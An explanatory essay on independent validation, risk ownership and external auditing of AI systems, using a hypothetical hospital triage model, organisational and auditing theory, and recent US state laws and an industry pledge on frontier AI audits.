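# Independent validation and risk ownership for trustworthy AI systems

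## What independent validation, risk ownership and external governance are

Independent validation is the testing and critical review of an AI model, its documentation and its use by people who did not build it and do not gain from its approval. Risk ownership means that a named person or body answers for a particular risk and has the power to manage it. External governance covers the rules, audits, supervision and sanctions that outside bodies apply to an organisation that builds or uses AI. These practices come largely from banking, accounting and engineering, and governments and companies now apply them to AI systems in the hope of making them trustworthy. An organisation can fill all these roles and still run a faulty system, because the people in them may lack the power to change it.

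Trustworthiness covers more than accuracy, so no single test score can settle whether an AI system deserves trust. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists seven characteristics of trustworthy systems. Such a system should be valid and reliable, meaning that it does its intended job and keeps doing it. It should also be safe, able to withstand attacks and recover from them, open enough that somebody can answer for its results, and explainable to the people who use it. Finally, it should protect privacy and be fair, which includes keeping harmful bias in check. NIST, which is now revising the framework, treats validity and reliability as necessary for the rest. It also warns that a highly secure system can still be unfair, and that the characteristics can conflict. For example, techniques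 that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse.

### A hospital and its urgency model

Suppose a hospital buys a model that ranks the patients in its emergency department by urgency, using each patient's age, vital signs and the nurse's notes on arrival. Doctors see patients in that order, though they may depart from it.

A software company, the developer, built the model from the records of other hospitals. The hospital is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the model. It has no access to the training data and cannot retrain the model. A medical-device regulator and a health inspectorate are external to both organisations. The regulator decides whether the company may sell the product, and the inspectorate checks how the hospital treats its patients.

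Older people with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may have no fever. Suppose the model ranks such patients too low, and the developer's tests missed this because the hospitals that supplied the data saw few of them. NIST notes that a developer and a deployer may perceive the trustworthiness of the same system differently. Here, the company sees good average accuracy across its customers, while the hospital sees these patients waiting too long.

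The validators in this example are a small data unit inside the hospital. They run the model on last year's patients, compare its rankings with what happened to those patients, read the developer's documentation and watch how nurses use the list. NIST, following an international quality standard, defines validation as confirmation, through objective evidence, that a product meets the requirements "for a specific intended use or application". The intended use matters because good results at the hospitals where the developer tested its model are weak evidence about an emergency department with older patients. The developer's validation therefore cannot replace the hospital's own.

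### Independent of whom?

The data unit is independent of the developer, and its members lose nothing if the product turns out to be poor. But they work for the deployer, a hospital whose managers set the unit's budget, have already paid for the model, and have promised the board shorter waiting times. A validator can be free of one interest and exposed to another, so when a model is said to have had "independent validation", readers also need to know which interests the validator is free of.

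Published definitions of "third party" differ. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use the term for people external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this would include an employee from another department of the hospital deploying the system. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) distinguishes third-party providers from the firms that develop or deploy AI. On that reading, an assessment by the other department would be the deployer checking itself.

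*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, treats independence as a matter of degree. It depends on how much the developer or deployer controls which systems the assessors examine, what they may ask and whether anyone else sees the findings. This is more useful than a yes-or-no label. If the hospital's managers can narrow the unit's questions or withhold its report, the unit has little independence, even if it is entirely separate from the developer.

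Low independence does, however, make it easier to get information. The data unit can use patient records that an outsider might wait months for. Kim and colleagues note that outside auditors may lack critical data, while inside auditors may have a conflict of interest. According to the UK government, assurance providers name poor access to information as a barrier to their work. Their clients may withhold material to protect commercial secrets, or because they fear that sharing too much will weaken the system's security. In the hospital case, nobody has all the information. The developer knows the inside of the model, the data unit knows the patients, and an outside auditor may at first know neither.

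Reviewers need expertise and independence, but they also need enough standing to bring about changes, because otherwise managers can ignore their findings. Bank supervisors call critical review by people with all three "effective challenge".

### The risk owner

Somebody also has to answer for the risk that an urgent patient waits too long. The standard definition of a risk owner, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in 2009, is a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk". ISO's general standard, ISO 31000 *Risk management* (2018), no longer includes the term in its list of definitions but still covers the idea in its clause on organisational roles. *ISO 31000:2018 5.4.3*, a compliance guide from The Art of Service, paraphrases the clause as saying that top management should identify the individuals who have both the accountability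 and the authority to manage particular risks.

Accountability is the duty to answer for an outcome and bear the consequences. Authority is the power to decide, in this case to spend money, change how staff use the list or switch it off. eSSIF-Lab's glossary entry *Risk Owner* gives a reason for one person to hold both. Whoever owns an objective has the right and the duty to pursue it, which includes managing the risks to it. The owner may delegate tasks but remains answerable.

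Advisera's *Risk owners vs. asset owners in ISO 27001:2013*, a consultancy's article on information security, gives a more practical explanation. Advisera believes risk owners were introduced because "asset owners" often lacked the authority to resolve a problem. For example, an IT administrator looks after a server every day, but the head of IT can pay for better protection. Similarly, the senior triage nurse runs the list on every shift and may be the first to notice that something is wrong, but the clinical director of the emergency department is the one who can suspend it. The clinical director is therefore the natural risk owner by ISO's definition.

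A hospital could easily arrange this differently, with the board naming an "AI lead" in the quality office as owner of the risk. The AI lead signs the risk register and chairs a monthly meeting, while the purchasing office controls the contract and the clinical director decides how doctors work. When the data unit reports the sepsis flaw, the AI lead can write memos but cannot suspend the list. Ownership without authority leaves only a duty to explain and a person to blame. It also gives the people who could suspend the list less reason to look at the problem, because the register lists somebody else as its owner.

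Official guidance does not always specify the authority that risk owners need. The Australian Department of Finance's *RMG 211*, a guide for government bodies, describes risk owners as accountable for managing, monitoring, reporting and escalating risks, and gives "control owners" the job of implementing and maintaining the controls. This description lists duties but no powers. Escalation can make up for missing authority by passing the decision to someone who has more, but only if it reaches a person who can stop the system and is willing to decide whether to.

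The clinical director can restrict or suspend the list, but only the company that developed the model can correct it. The hospital therefore owns the risk of harm in its emergency department, and someone at the company has to own the risk of selling a defective product. The contract between them determines how quickly the company fixes a problem that the hospital finds.

### The three lines model

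Many organisations arrange such roles according to the three lines model, which divides duties between those who run a risk, those who advise on it and challenge its handling, and internal auditors who report to the board. *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a history of the model by the software vendor Protecht, traces it to a 2003 paper in which the UK's financial regulator noted that many firms had adopted "three lines of defence". The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, published its own version in 2013 and dropped the word "defence" in 2020. The IIA's *Statements of Position* page lists another update on 8 July 2026, which kept the core structure (Mims, 2026, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*).

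In the hospital, the emergency department is the first line, which delivers the service and manages its risks. The data unit is part of the second line, the specialists who support, monitor and challenge the first. Internal audit is the third line. Its staff would check whether the data unit does its job, whether the emergency department responds, and whether the board hears about it when either fails. They would not normally test the urgency model themselves.

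According to the 2020 version of the model, which the IIA lightly revised in 2024, the second line is "never fully independent from management", whatever its reporting lines, because its work is part of management's decisions. This applies to most in-house validators of AI. A direct line from the data unit to the board, which the IIA allows for, would help, but the unit would still be part of management.

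Internal audit is independent because the board hires and fires the chief auditor, approves the audit plan and meets the auditor in private, and because auditors have unrestricted access to people and records. In return, they stay out of management decisions. An internal auditor who finds that the sepsis warning went unanswered can tell the board but cannot suspend the list. Internal audit is the most independent line but has no operational power, so it depends on the board to act on its findings.

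External auditors and regulators are outside the three lines. The IIA calls outside auditors "external assurance providers", who add to the internal work because the law requires it or the board or management asks for it. It counts regulators among the organisation's stakeholders. *Three lines of defence* (Holden, 2021), a guide for boards, includes inspection by an external body among the sources of assurance, for example by a Royal College, one of the British professional bodies for doctors.

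Internal and external review differ in who receives the report. In *Risk management roles and responsibilities* (2025), guidance from VMIA, a public body in the Australian state of Victoria, internal auditors report to the audit committee and the executives, while external auditors, who mainly examine the financial statements, report to Parliament and oversight bodies. It is much harder for managers to suppress a finding that has already been reported outside the organisation.

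### Evaluation, audit, certification and supervision

People often use the words for these activities interchangeably, as Bogen complains, and the confusion has consequences, because each activity answers a different question.

| Activity | What it examines | In the hospital example | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of a model | The model's behaviour | The data unit runs the model on past patients | Measurements, such as the share of sepsis cases it ranks too low |
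| Audit of an organisation | Practices and records, against stated criteria | An audit firm checks whether the hospital validated the model and acted on the results | Findings or a formal opinion |
| Certification | Conformity with a published standard | A certification body checks the developer's quality management | A certificate |
| Supervision | Compliance with the law over time | The regulator and the inspectorate demand reports and inspect | Orders, penalties or withdrawal of permission |

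A hospital that follows every procedure can pass an audit with a flawed model if the procedures never require a separate check of how the model performs for older patients. A badly run hospital can also have a good model but no plan for a decline in the model's performance. Writers also use the terms differently. Kim and colleagues reserve "audit" for work on a system's outcomes, usually after deployment, and use "assurance" for work that also covers the process behind those outcomes and continues throughout the system's life. Other writers refer to technology audits and process audits. In a third-party audit, in the sense closest to financial practice, an outside body checks an organisation's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information where necessary. These audits vary greatly in depth. For developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models),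 a proposed scale of AI Assurance Levels from 1 to 4 grades how much confidence an audit provides.

Certifiers are usually checked through accreditation, in which a national body (UKAS in Britain) confirms that a firm is competent and impartial enough to test, inspect or certify. The UK government reported in September 2025 that certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but that no UKAS-accredited organisation had issued any and that their quality was hard to judge. An AI system's certificate can also go out of date quickly, since the developer may update the model a week after the inspection.

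Supervision differs from the rest in its legal force. An auditor needs a contract or a legal mandate to gain access, and usually produces a report. A public authority can compel answers and, where the law allows it, order the hospital to stop using the model, but it may have too few staff to find out that the model exists.

### Formal roles and actual control

A formal oversight role is a duty to check or approve an AI system, assigned by a law, a policy or an organisation chart. Actual control is the demonstrated ability of whoever holds that role to change, delay or stop the system when there is reason to. Much writing on AI assessment does not address the difference. Bogen found that nearly all the goals people set for assessments rest on the assumption that assessments will somehow motivate institutions to reduce the risks they uncover, but that ideas about how this will happen differ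 dramatically.

Two hospitals with identical organisation charts could handle the sepsis flaw in opposite ways. In one, the clinical director reads the data unit's report and the same day takes patients over seventy off the automatic ranking until the developer delivers a correction. In the other, the report goes to a committee that meets every quarter, the committee asks for more data, and the ranking stays in use. A validator who has never stopped a model is not necessarily weak and may have seen only good models, so the most informative cases are those in which there was a reason to intervene.

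Auditors make a related distinction between the design effectiveness and operating effectiveness of individual safeguards, or controls. ISO defines a control as a measure that maintains or modifies risk, and notes that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". This can happen because the control was a bad idea or because nobody carried it out properly. Design effectiveness is whether a control would work if people carried it out as written. Operating effectiveness is whether, over a period of time, people did carry it out and it worked. The IIA covers both when it says that boards want to hear from internal audit that processes are "appropriately designed and operating as intended".

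Suppose the hospital requires the data unit to compare rankings with outcomes every month, and the clinical director to suspend the list if too many urgent cases waited too long. If the rule specifies one average for all patients, that average hides what happens to older people with sepsis. Staff could follow the rule faithfully for years without noticing the harm, because the design is at fault. If the rule requires separate figures by age, but the unit skipped five months after a colleague left, or the director saw the figures and did nothing, the design is sound and the operation failed. A careful reader can find the faulty average in the policy document, but the skipped months and ignored figures show up only in dated records of what people did, so auditors test operation by sampling those records over a period.

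## Theory: when a formal right to oversee becomes real authority

Dated records can show that a clinical director received the monthly figures and did nothing, but they do not explain why people with the right to decide so often leave the decision to someone else. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) offered an economic explanation that writers on AI have since taken up. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A person with formal authority can always reverse a subordinate's choice, but has little reason to do so if the subordinate knows far more and the two want broadly similar things.

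### An owner who knows less than the developer

The model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who looks for proposals. In the hospital example, the clinical director is the principal and the company that developed the urgency model is the agent. The company could make several changes to its product, and the director approves one of them or none. The options look alike to anyone who has not studied them, and at least one would do serious damage. Each side learns either exactly what every option would do or nothing. The director learns this with probability E and the company with probability e, and each can raise its probability by working harder.

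With probability E, the director is informed and picks the best option for the hospital, whatever the company proposed. With probability (1 − E)e, only the company is informed. It then proposes the option it prefers, and the director approves it because any other choice would be a guess. If neither is informed, nothing changes. For illustration, if E = 0.2 and e = 0.9, the director decides 20% of cases and 8% end without a change. The company decides the other 72%, though the director signs those approvals too.

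Approving blindly can be sensible. Let B be the value to the hospital of its best option, and α the fraction of that value which the company's favourite option provides on average. With blind approval, the hospital's expected value before the cost of effort is EB + (1 − E)eαB. If α is 0.6, this is about 0.63B, compared with 0.2B if the director rejects everything they have not understood. Trust also reduces checking, because the benefit of being informed, (1 − αe)B, falls from 0.46B to 0.19B if α rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The director therefore has least reason to look closely at a competent company whose interests seem close to the hospital's.

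Overload and urgency shift real authority further towards the agent. A principal with many subordinates learns less about the work of each, and one who must decide quickly makes only a cursory check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) raises the same problem for AI oversight, in the question of how many agents one expert can supervise without too much fatigue or too many errors. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the best-run firm is always somewhat overloaded, because a busy boss will not overrule people and so encourages them to look for good proposals. But that result is based only on the firm's profit and does not account for harm to others, such as patients who wait too long.

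The company may also prefer to keep the director ignorant. Let β be the share of its own best outcome that the company still gets when the director makes the choice. According to the model, the company gains from telling the director more only if β is greater than e. With e = 0.9, the director's choice would have to give the company over 90% of what it would get from its own best option. A company that knows its product well thus has good reason to say little about it, even when acting in good faith. A hospital that wants documentation therefore has reason to require it in the contract.

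Some of the model's assumptions fit safety badly. Real knowledge comes in degrees, and money influences developers, which the basic version of the model leaves out. A more serious problem is the assumption that the agent's favourite option never leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing, which is false of an update that pushes patients with sepsis down the list. Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that if the agent can supply verifiable evidence, an uninformed principal can refuse to approve anything until the agent has ruled out the harmful option. The director could therefore demand results by age group before signing, without understanding how the AI model works. This gives the director some real power beyond the formal right, as long as the director knows what to ask for and somebody can check the answer. Independent validators can help with both.

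A right to stop something that is already running is weaker than a right to approve it beforehand. In the model, the principal reverses a decision only when the gain outweighs the burden of reversing it. Switching off the urgency list would mean going back to ranking patients by hand, so a director might reasonably tolerate a moderate flaw that would have justified rejecting the product a year earlier.

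*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that these theories largely predate modern AI and do not consider organisations in which an AI model is one of the decision-makers. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) extends the distinction to that case. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority, even if managers keep the formal sign-off. The hospital's list has this authority on a busy night, when doctors are allowed to depart from it but have no time to check whether they should. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) treats human approval as substantive only if the approver can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks, and override or escalate the recommendation.

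### Access, detection, reporting and action

An overseer's work leads to a fix only if the overseer gets access to the system and its records, detects the flaw and reports it, and somebody with the power to act then does so. The probability of a fix is the product of four conditional probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

P(fix) = P(access) × P(detection, given access) × P(reporting, given detection) × P(action, given reporting)

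Accounting researchers have long used a shorter version, Linda DeAngelo's 1981 definition of audit quality as the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count it as one of the two most cited definitions. The definition ends with the report, which makes sense when investors can read a published audit and sell their shares. But an assessor who finds a flaw in an AI system usually has to persuade the organisation that built or bought it to act.

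The figures below are illustrative.

| Situation | Access | Detection | Reporting | Action | Serious flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 14% |
| Better access and testing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Better reporting and action | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 45% |
| All four improved | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 66% |

If half of the serious flaws found are reported, and half of those reported are acted on, three quarters of serious flaws would remain even with perfect access and perfect tests. An organisation that hires better testers and changes nothing else may therefore see little benefit.

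The steps also affect one another. If managers ignore analysts' reports, the analysts may stop writing them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* uses the aviation term "authority gradient" for a gap in experience and rank so wide that junior people stop voicing concerns. The term fairly describes the gap between a data analyst and a clinical director.

The formula leaves out false alarms and the flaws that a developer corrects because it expects an inspection. It also describes a single overseer. Two overseers who each fix 14% of flaws, and whose failures are unrelated, would together fix 26%. The second adds less if both report to the same unwilling director.

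### An auditor who needs the client

Payment affects reporting most directly. An auditor whom the auditee chooses and pays has a reason to keep the auditee happy. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets out DeAngelo's account of this problem. What an auditor learns about a client in the first year makes later audits cheaper, so competing firms bid below cost for the first year and expect to recover the loss from later fees. The auditor loses those later profits if the client changes auditors, which gives the client bargaining power. But an auditor who gives in also risks losing other clients if this is discovered. DeAngelo saw the profits from those other clients as a "collateral bond" and concluded that large audit firms should be more independent.

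Simunic and Stein were not fully convinced, because nobody had shown that the assumed learning curve exists in auditing, and they found the link between the size of the bond and the chance of discovering a breach very vague. The second objection matters for AI because a reputation gives an auditor a reason to report the flaws it finds but does not make difficult flaws easier to find.

*Does Size Matter?* (2000), a later accounting study, found that among companies in possible distress, larger clients were more likely to receive an audit report doubting their survival. Larger clients also had smaller accruals, the accounting entries that give managers room to adjust earnings. These results do not show auditors simply favouring their biggest clients. Auditors face lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and fear of both may well have outweighed the fee.

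Theorists disagree more about credit rating agencies, which are paid by the issuers whose bonds they rate. Cole and Cooley (2014), in *Rating Agencies*, present a model in which reputation keeps ratings sound even though issuers pay. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, formally test the reputation argument and end up advocating a different business model, which they call "platform-pays". Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, argue that issuers shop around and buy only the most favourable rating, so two competing agencies can serve investors worse than one. In their model, agencies are more prone to inflate ratings when many investors take ratings at face value, or when getting caught does the agencies little harm.

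Much therefore depends on whether readers can tell soon enough that an assessment was too lenient. Buyers of AI systems often cannot, and assessors of a new kind of model have little track record to lose, so reputation probably offers less protection than it does in financial auditing. Two remedies that Bolton and colleagues propose would transfer easily to AI. Clients would pay before they see the result, and every result would become public.

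Liability gives auditors another reason to be honest, since a careless or lenient report becomes expensive if people who relied on it can recover their losses from the auditor. But a court has to know what a careful audit would have included, and AI auditing has few settled standards.

Assessors of frontier AI may depend on developers for access as well as money. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that developers take part voluntarily and that an assessor needs their cooperation to see the next model. Even an assessor funded by charitable grants may therefore soften a conclusion to keep that access. Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of funding, including insurers, regulators and an industry-wide levy, but recommend none yet because so little evidence exists. A field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat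 provides some evidence.

Raising the penalties on developers may be a poor substitute for giving auditors good reasons to check. In an inspection game, a developer decides whether to break a known rule and an auditor decides whether to check. If the developer gains 1 by breaking the rule but pays a penalty of 4 if the auditor checks, it is indifferent between complying and cheating when the auditor checks a quarter of the time. If a check costs the auditor 1 and catching a violation earns 5, the auditor is indifferent when the developer cheats a fifth of the time. These are the equilibrium rates, because at any others one side would change its behaviour. If the penalty rises to 10, the auditor checks only a tenth of the time, and the developer still cheats a fifth of the time.

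In the "paradox of penalties", the rate of compliance depends only on the auditor's payoffs. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies this idea to the training of AI models. An auditor who must check on a fixed schedule does not choose whether to check, which is an argument for mandatory audits.

Rewarding auditors is a separate problem. *Both eyes open* (2023) considers governments that pay private regulators of AI. A bounty for each unsafe company they catch would pay regulators nothing when companies behave well, however vigilant the regulators were. The alternative is to pay all the regulators and take the money back if a company they supervise turns out to have done wrong.

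### Decoupling and the audit society

A hospital might also appoint an AI lead without expecting that person to control anything. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many offices and procedures because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as proper. Adopting them brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not the work improves. But general rules often fit particular tasks badly, and close inspection would expose the misfit. Organisations therefore decouple their formal structure from their daily practice and avoid comparing the two. Meyer and Rowan's examples include hospitals that try to ignore their cure rates and schools that play down measures of achievement. Inspection becomes a ceremony in which accreditors and boards of trustees accept credentials at face value.

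They expected this mainly where output is hard to judge, since customers who can easily evaluate a product gain a good deal of control over it. The output of much of AI safety is hard to judge. The hospital can measure how long its patients wait, but a company has no equally simple way to measure whether its safety committee has prevented a disaster.

Meyer and Rowan argue that people in decoupled organisations who publicly support the formal structure also commit themselves to making things work backstage, and that this may be the best way to get real effort out of them. They therefore do not regard decoupling as fraud. They take no position on whether decoupled organisations are effective overall.

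Michael Power brought a similar scepticism to auditing in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) and *Organised Uncertainty* (2007). According to Frimpong's *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026), Power argues in the later book that audit and risk procedures multiply the categories in which organisations document risk without necessarily reducing the uncertainty. Organisations start aiming to be auditable and defensible and lose sight of the risk itself. A hospital in this condition would have a signed form for every month but no figures on older patients with sepsis.

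### The Governance Inversion Hypothesis

Under decoupling, new committees leave control roughly where it was. Frimpong proposes that they can reduce it. According to the Governance Inversion Hypothesis, growing regulatory pressure on organisations that rely heavily on AI may make governance more visible while weakening their control over the systems. Frimpong describes four mechanisms:

- **Fragmentation of authority.** Compliance, legal, data and security departments each acquire a share of the decision, until nobody clearly holds it.
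- **Symbolic governance.** The organisation sets up bodies that show responsibility to outsiders but cannot intervene, such as an ethics committee without a veto.
- **Externalisation of control.** The organisation remains accountable, but vendors and cloud providers control the system and increasingly also the tools for complying with the rules.
- **Authority paralysis.** People with oversight duties fear liability or do not know whose decision it is, so they wait, while the system goes on changing.

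At the hospital, a director who could once have suspended the list in an afternoon might now wait for the lawyers, the data-protection officer and an ethics committee. Frimpong expects the effect to be strongest where the AI is complex, the organisation depends on vendors and its internal overseers are already weak. Frimpong objects to assuming that regulation ensures control, not to regulation itself.

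Frimpong offers no data and calls the propositions exploratory. They draw support from older research on complex organisations and from a mapping of AI governance roles by Frimpong and Botchey (2026), which found many of the roles advisory, short of resources and poorly established. That finding fits decoupling as well as it fits inversion. Showing inversion would require evidence that the same organisations had more control before the rules were introduced.

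It is also unclear whether regulation is the cause. A hospital that buys a model from a vendor loses control over it with or without a regulator, and opaque, high-stakes systems are both harder to control and more likely to attract regulation. One of Frimpong's six propositions is also nearly circular, because it predicts inversion in organisations with extensive formal governance and dispersed authority, and both features are among the suggested signs of inversion.

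Aghion and Tirole's work only partly supports the hypothesis. An agent who answers to several principals with different aims may play them off against each other. But their disagreement may also make a veto more likely and give each a reason to investigate instead of relying on the others. Fragmentation and paralysis are the mechanisms most worth testing, because new rules could plausibly cause both.

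### What a weak role can leave behind

An AI lead who cannot suspend anything can still send the clinical director a dated memo warning of a risk. If a patient later dies, the director cannot claim that nobody knew. Meyer and Rowan observe that organisations adopt accepted procedures partly to avoid claims of negligence. But these procedures can also make such claims harder to defend against, since an ignored warning from the organisation's own expert is far worse in court than no warning.

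A formal right to intervene can also bring liability for failing to use it. Aghion and Tirole report growing support among legal specialists for also considering real authority, by holding directors and parent companies more liable when they oversee few activities and so could have known about each. But owners may respond to greater liability by moving dangerous activities into separate companies, as appears to have happened in the United States after new environmental liability rules.

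Formal roles give people standing too. *Behavioural feasible set* cites work by Dewatripont and Tirole on advocacy inside organisations. Advocates supply selective information, but competition between them limits this because the losing side can appeal. A data unit with a recognised right to object can take the sepsis finding to the board, whereas an objection from an analyst without such a role is treated as a mere complaint.

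However, all these benefits arrive late, and they depend on a court, regulator or board using the record. They are therefore a reason to keep and strengthen weak roles, but not to rely on those roles in the meantime.

### Predictions that evidence can check

If information turns a formal right into control, overseers with fewer systems to review, more time and better access should change more decisions, and a new right of approval without these should change few. Aghion and Tirole warn against simply counting how often a boss overrules subordinates, since subordinates stop making proposals they expect the boss to reject. A boss may also choose not to overrule them on minor matters. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, proposes a score for the gap between documented and practised authority, based partly on decision logs, but has not yet tested it.

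If the argument about payment is right, auditors with the same skills will report more problems once someone other than the auditee chooses and pays them. But the arithmetic of the four steps implies that tougher reports will fix little where nobody has to act on them.

The other theories make different predictions about what follows a new rule. If organisations decouple, they should add oversight roles quickly while the share of known flaws they fix stays flat, especially where performance is hard to measure. If Frimpong is right, the time between a warning and an intervention should grow as the same organisation adds layers, even for comparable systems. If weak roles are valuable for the records and standing they create, they may have little visible effect for a few years, until courts, regulators and boards begin to cite the warnings that overseers put on file.

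## What current laws and pledges give outside auditors on paper

Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have written outside auditors or evaluators into their rules for AI, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire them. These laws and pledges differ greatly in how much an auditor could do about a fault. The theory of the four steps suggests six points of comparison: who picks the auditor, who pays, what the auditor may see, who reads the report, who can penalise the developer, and whether anybody outside the company can stop a release. Most of the rules are too new for anyone to know how well they work, but their design can already be examined.

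### The Illinois audit law

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the first US state law to require the largest AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, despite what Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) as the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers.

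The audit duty applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The Act covers only "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A hospital model that ranks patients with sepsis too low would fall outside this definition even if it harmed hundreds of people one by one.

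The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. From then on, the company must hire an auditor every year. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until well after the duty begins.

Also from 2028, each company must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the company decides whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it makes sure that staff carry out the plan. The statute confines the audit to the section of the Act that contains this duty, although Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours and the protection of whistleblowers are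 in other sections, so the auditor need not check either.

The Act lists the topics that a framework must address but does not specify how strict the framework must be. A company could set a lenient threshold for dangerous capabilities, follow it faithfully and receive a clean report. The auditor mainly checks whether the company kept its promises. That is useful, but a reader of the report would still have to judge whether the promises were adequate.

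One clause of the Act goes further than most rules on risk ownership by requiring the auditor to assess the company's internal controls in detail, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying them out. The Act does not define "empowerment". An auditor who took the word seriously would ask for records of when those people last delayed a launch or refused an exception, but a less demanding auditor might accept an organisation chart.

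### Choosing, paying and informing the Illinois auditor

The developer picks the auditor and may pay the fee. Payment cannot depend on the results, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it. These rules would prevent the crudest arrangements, but the developer could still replace a strict auditor with a milder one the following year, which is the source of pressure DeAngelo identified in financial auditing. The Illinois General Assembly also left "financial interest" undefined, so it is unclear whether a firm could sell the developer consulting services alongside the audit.

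The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the company publishes under the Act. The company may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises and restricting copying and note-taking. These rules protect real secrets, but an auditor with few notes will find it hard to defend a finding that the company disputes. The Act grants access to "materials" but does not expressly give the auditor a right to test the model or interview its engineers. Both may be necessary to learn whether a safeguard works.

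Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may remove trade secrets and details that could endanger security or public safety, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. The officials can ask to see the report, but only with the permitted redactions. Another clause exempts any unredacted copies they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some. The auditor has no duty to report directly to the state, so the authorities receive the findings through the audited company.

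Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, by suing for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The Act provides no penalty for an auditor who writes a careless report.

### California, New York and Virginia

Apart from the audit, the Illinois law closely resembles California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act in scope and substance (DLA Piper, 2026). All three require large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Under California's law, developers must also describe how they use outside assessors and disclose how involved those assessors were with a new model, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so. In 2024, California's legislature passed a broader bill, SB 1047, that would have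 required annual third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

These laws require incident reports, which give the state information that does not depend on auditors. New York and Illinois allow developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and California allows 15 days. However, these reports arrive after something has gone wrong, and the developer must first recognise that an incident has occurred.

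Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two new Californian laws from 2026 that deal with the auditors themselves. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency is to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for "independent verification organisations", a common American term for outside assessors of AI. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not listed from offering or conducting an AI audit. In Virginia, HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of such organisations and recommend legislation, which lawmakers could take up in early 2027. The Transparency Coalition is an advocacy group that advised on the Illinois bill and testified on the Californian ones, so it is well informed but has a stake in their success.

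Illinois therefore requires developers to hire auditors but does not license them. California is building a registration scheme for auditors, though its frontier law does not require anyone to hire one. The two could complement each other, since several of the largest developers are based in California and might well use an auditor on its registry for an Illinois audit. But the state can use a registry mainly to identify auditors. Whether it also keeps out bad ones will depend on the standards the working groups produce and on whether anyone checks the auditors' work against them.

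### The White House pledge

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The document has fewer than 400 words, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). It commits each company to four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length. The first layer is internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats. Second, the company must "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls work and any problems get fixed. Third, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls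 are operating as intended. Fourth, an independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers, receives their reports and follows up the issues they raise.

This arrangement resembles the three lines model with an outside auditor added. The auditor's findings go to a committee of directors who do not run the company, and that committee could order a delay, which no auditor could impose. But the commitment does not specify what the auditor may see, who pays, what the company must publish or what happens after a bad report. The companies also write the controls, so an auditor who checks whether they work "as intended" is checking them against the company's own intentions.

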